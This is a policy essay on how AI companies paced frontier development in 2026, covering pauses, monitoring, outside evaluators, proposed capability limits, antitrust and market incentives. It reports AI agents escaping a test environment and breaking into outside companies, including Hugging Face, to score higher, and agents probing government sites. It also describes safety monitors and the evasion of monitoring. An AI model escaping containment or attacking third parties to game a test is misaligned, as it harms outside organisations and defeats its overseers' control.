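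Conditional promises have some merit. A company might break an unconditional one as soon as it began to lose customers, and "we will if you will" is a sensible offer in a stag hunt. But OpenAI's clause only lets the company weaken its safeguards and doesn't require it to strengthen them when rivals do, so the least careful developer could end up setting the standard. The companies gave competition as their reason and did not say that AI had become less dangerous. As with governments in 2025, the temptation to race seems to have grown more than fear of AI has declined.

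### After the Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed environment where it was testing their hacking skills. The agents broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

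OpenAI's leaders had suggested in 2023 that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year, and in November 2025 the company had called for AI companies to agree on shared safety principles. Neither proposal led to a limit. The break-in changed OpenAI's actions more than its recommendations.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training through trial, error and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on August 18. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring with automated detectors that check the models' internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. If one of these systems flags a likely serious breach, staff are expected to stop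 the activity unless they can rule the breach out within 30 minutes. The monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. That may have been true, but OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival kept going.

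OpenAI didn't slow down for long either. On September 1 it rated its new model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, meaning that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it within days, with extra safeguards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Since OpenAI wrote the safeguards and decided they were adequate, outsiders can't easily tell whether the promise delayed anything.

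Later that month, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). No joint pause followed. As reports of misbehaving agents mounted, OpenAI stopped training its latest models a second time and said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The second pause ended on October 1.

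### Letting outsiders in

In September Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. He called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work inside the company and that Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

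The team's first report, in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the existence of redactions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Competition therefore limits how much outsiders can show the public, even when a company lets them see almost everything.

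In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no because METR is understaffed, is socially close to AI companies, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR also lacks a regulator's power to shut anything down. Still, evaluators who lose access can tell the public. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

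### A limit on how capable AI may become

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty.

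The proposal relies on a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the early stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. It is calculated from the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = e^loss.

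If a model gives the right word a probability of one in eight every time, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores while acknowledging that they would help competitors, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, records. On December 4 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit:

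- It misses what models learn later, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies could game it, by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making the model less capable.
- It would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that pursue the wrong goals.

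Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). These objections are reasonable, and a limit that stopped GPT-4.5 before o3 would be hard to defend. But any measure will restrain some companies sooner than others, so the companies may find it harder to agree once they start choosing specific limits.

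The limits would also loosen as safety methods improved, which is sensible if the methods actually improve. But once memories of the break-in fade, companies will be under pressure to declare their safeguards good enough, much as banks pressed for lower capital requirements.

### What would preserve each step

The pauses and new safeguards after July were decisions by individual companies, not terms of a joint agreement. The table separates what the companies have done from what they have only proposed.

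| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Who could end it | What might preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings through the forum | Operating | Any member, by sharing less | Members' own need for warnings |
| OpenAI's two pauses | Over | | Nothing, as each was a one-time decision |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Operating | OpenAI | Lawsuits and fear of another break-in |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Operating | Anthropic | Embarrassment if it withdrew access |
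| OpenAI's outside assessors | Agreed | OpenAI, within its contracts | The contracts, while they last |
| Published loss figures | One set from each company | Either company, by not updating them | Very little |
| Common capability limits | Proposed | | A law, if a government passed one |

Law is the most dependable of these protections because it stays in force until someone changes it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a new framework to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish and explain the change. The California law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in less than ten minutes. Companies can also try to change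 the laws. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry favors.

Lawsuits over an incident can continue for years after the public has forgotten it. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit gives other companies a reason to maintain their monitoring. It could also make them less candid, because a frank incident report might become evidence against them.

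Insurance has done much less for AI than it did for nuclear power. AI companies have no mutual insurer like the one reactor owners have. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If insurers refuse to cover a risk, the companies bear it themselves, but also lose an outside party with a financial reason to inspect them.

Employees may stay worried about AI risks for longer than investors do. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that ignores them risks losing them to a rival. But many employees also own shares. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of its staff threatened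 to leave unless he returned, while they were expecting to sell some of their shares.

### The price of restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic are close competitors, and both have committed to buying large amounts of computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year and its computing commitments at $895 billion. The figures for OpenAI are about $70 billion and $750 billion. Each company has therefore committed to spend about eleven times its current annual revenue. Both need rapid growth to pay for these commitments, and a long pause could give customers time to move to a competitor.

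Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and OpenAI is also heading for a listing. A listed company's share price reflects daily what investors think of a delay. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Listing does help safety in one way, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about its risks. This discourages companies from lying about a danger, but it doesn't reduce the money they would lose by stopping development.

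### How antitrust law limits agreements

The companies could each lose less by slowing down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on rivals who agree to produce less. They might see an agreement to delay better models that way, whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that a group can't justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

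Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of cooperation among competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay installing the controls. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to protect themselves from newer competitors.

Sharing warnings carries less legal risk. In 2014 American antitrust authorities said that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Information about a new model's abilities is more sensitive because it can reveal a company's plans. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections for sharing.

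Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that each company could adopt individually. That carries less legal risk than a contract, though a court might still infer an agreement if the companies had coordinated. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law, and a limit that the government imposes isn't a private agreement. This may be one reason so many of their proposals ask governments to act. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce commitments that are now voluntary. Antitrust law doesn't explain why companies weakened the promises they had made separately, since those promises needed no one else's agreement.

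### Do AI companies share one another's fate?

American reactor owners accepted strict inspections because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Some evidence suggests AI companies are in the same position. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organizations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so no company can plausibly claim that only OpenAI has the problem. Regulation could also affect all of them at once. In the weeks before mid-July, Washington twice restricted or delayed access to advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). During the same period, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published calls for regulation.

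The evidence from customers and investors suggests the opposite. In September, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, demand for Astra was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Investors didn't pull back either. Parekh valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion in late November. Many businesses can switch AI providers quickly, whereas most households can't choose which reactor supplies their power. So an AI company can gain customers from a rival's accident, especially if it has a reputation for being careful.

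Whether an AI company gains or loses from a rival's accident probably depends on how bad the accident is. Suppose a rival's failure raises a company's profit by $4 billion a year. The company still loses overall if the resulting rules and public hostility cost it more than that. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't seem to have been that costly, but an attack that shut down hospitals might be. Companies may therefore have a strong shared interest in preventing a catastrophe but a much weaker one in preventing smaller failures that could serve as warnings.

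That interest may be stronger for AI companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing because, like utilities, they have a lot to lose from a public backlash. But they could keep running existing models in their data centers even if governments stopped them from training new ones, while a utility can't do much with a closed reactor.
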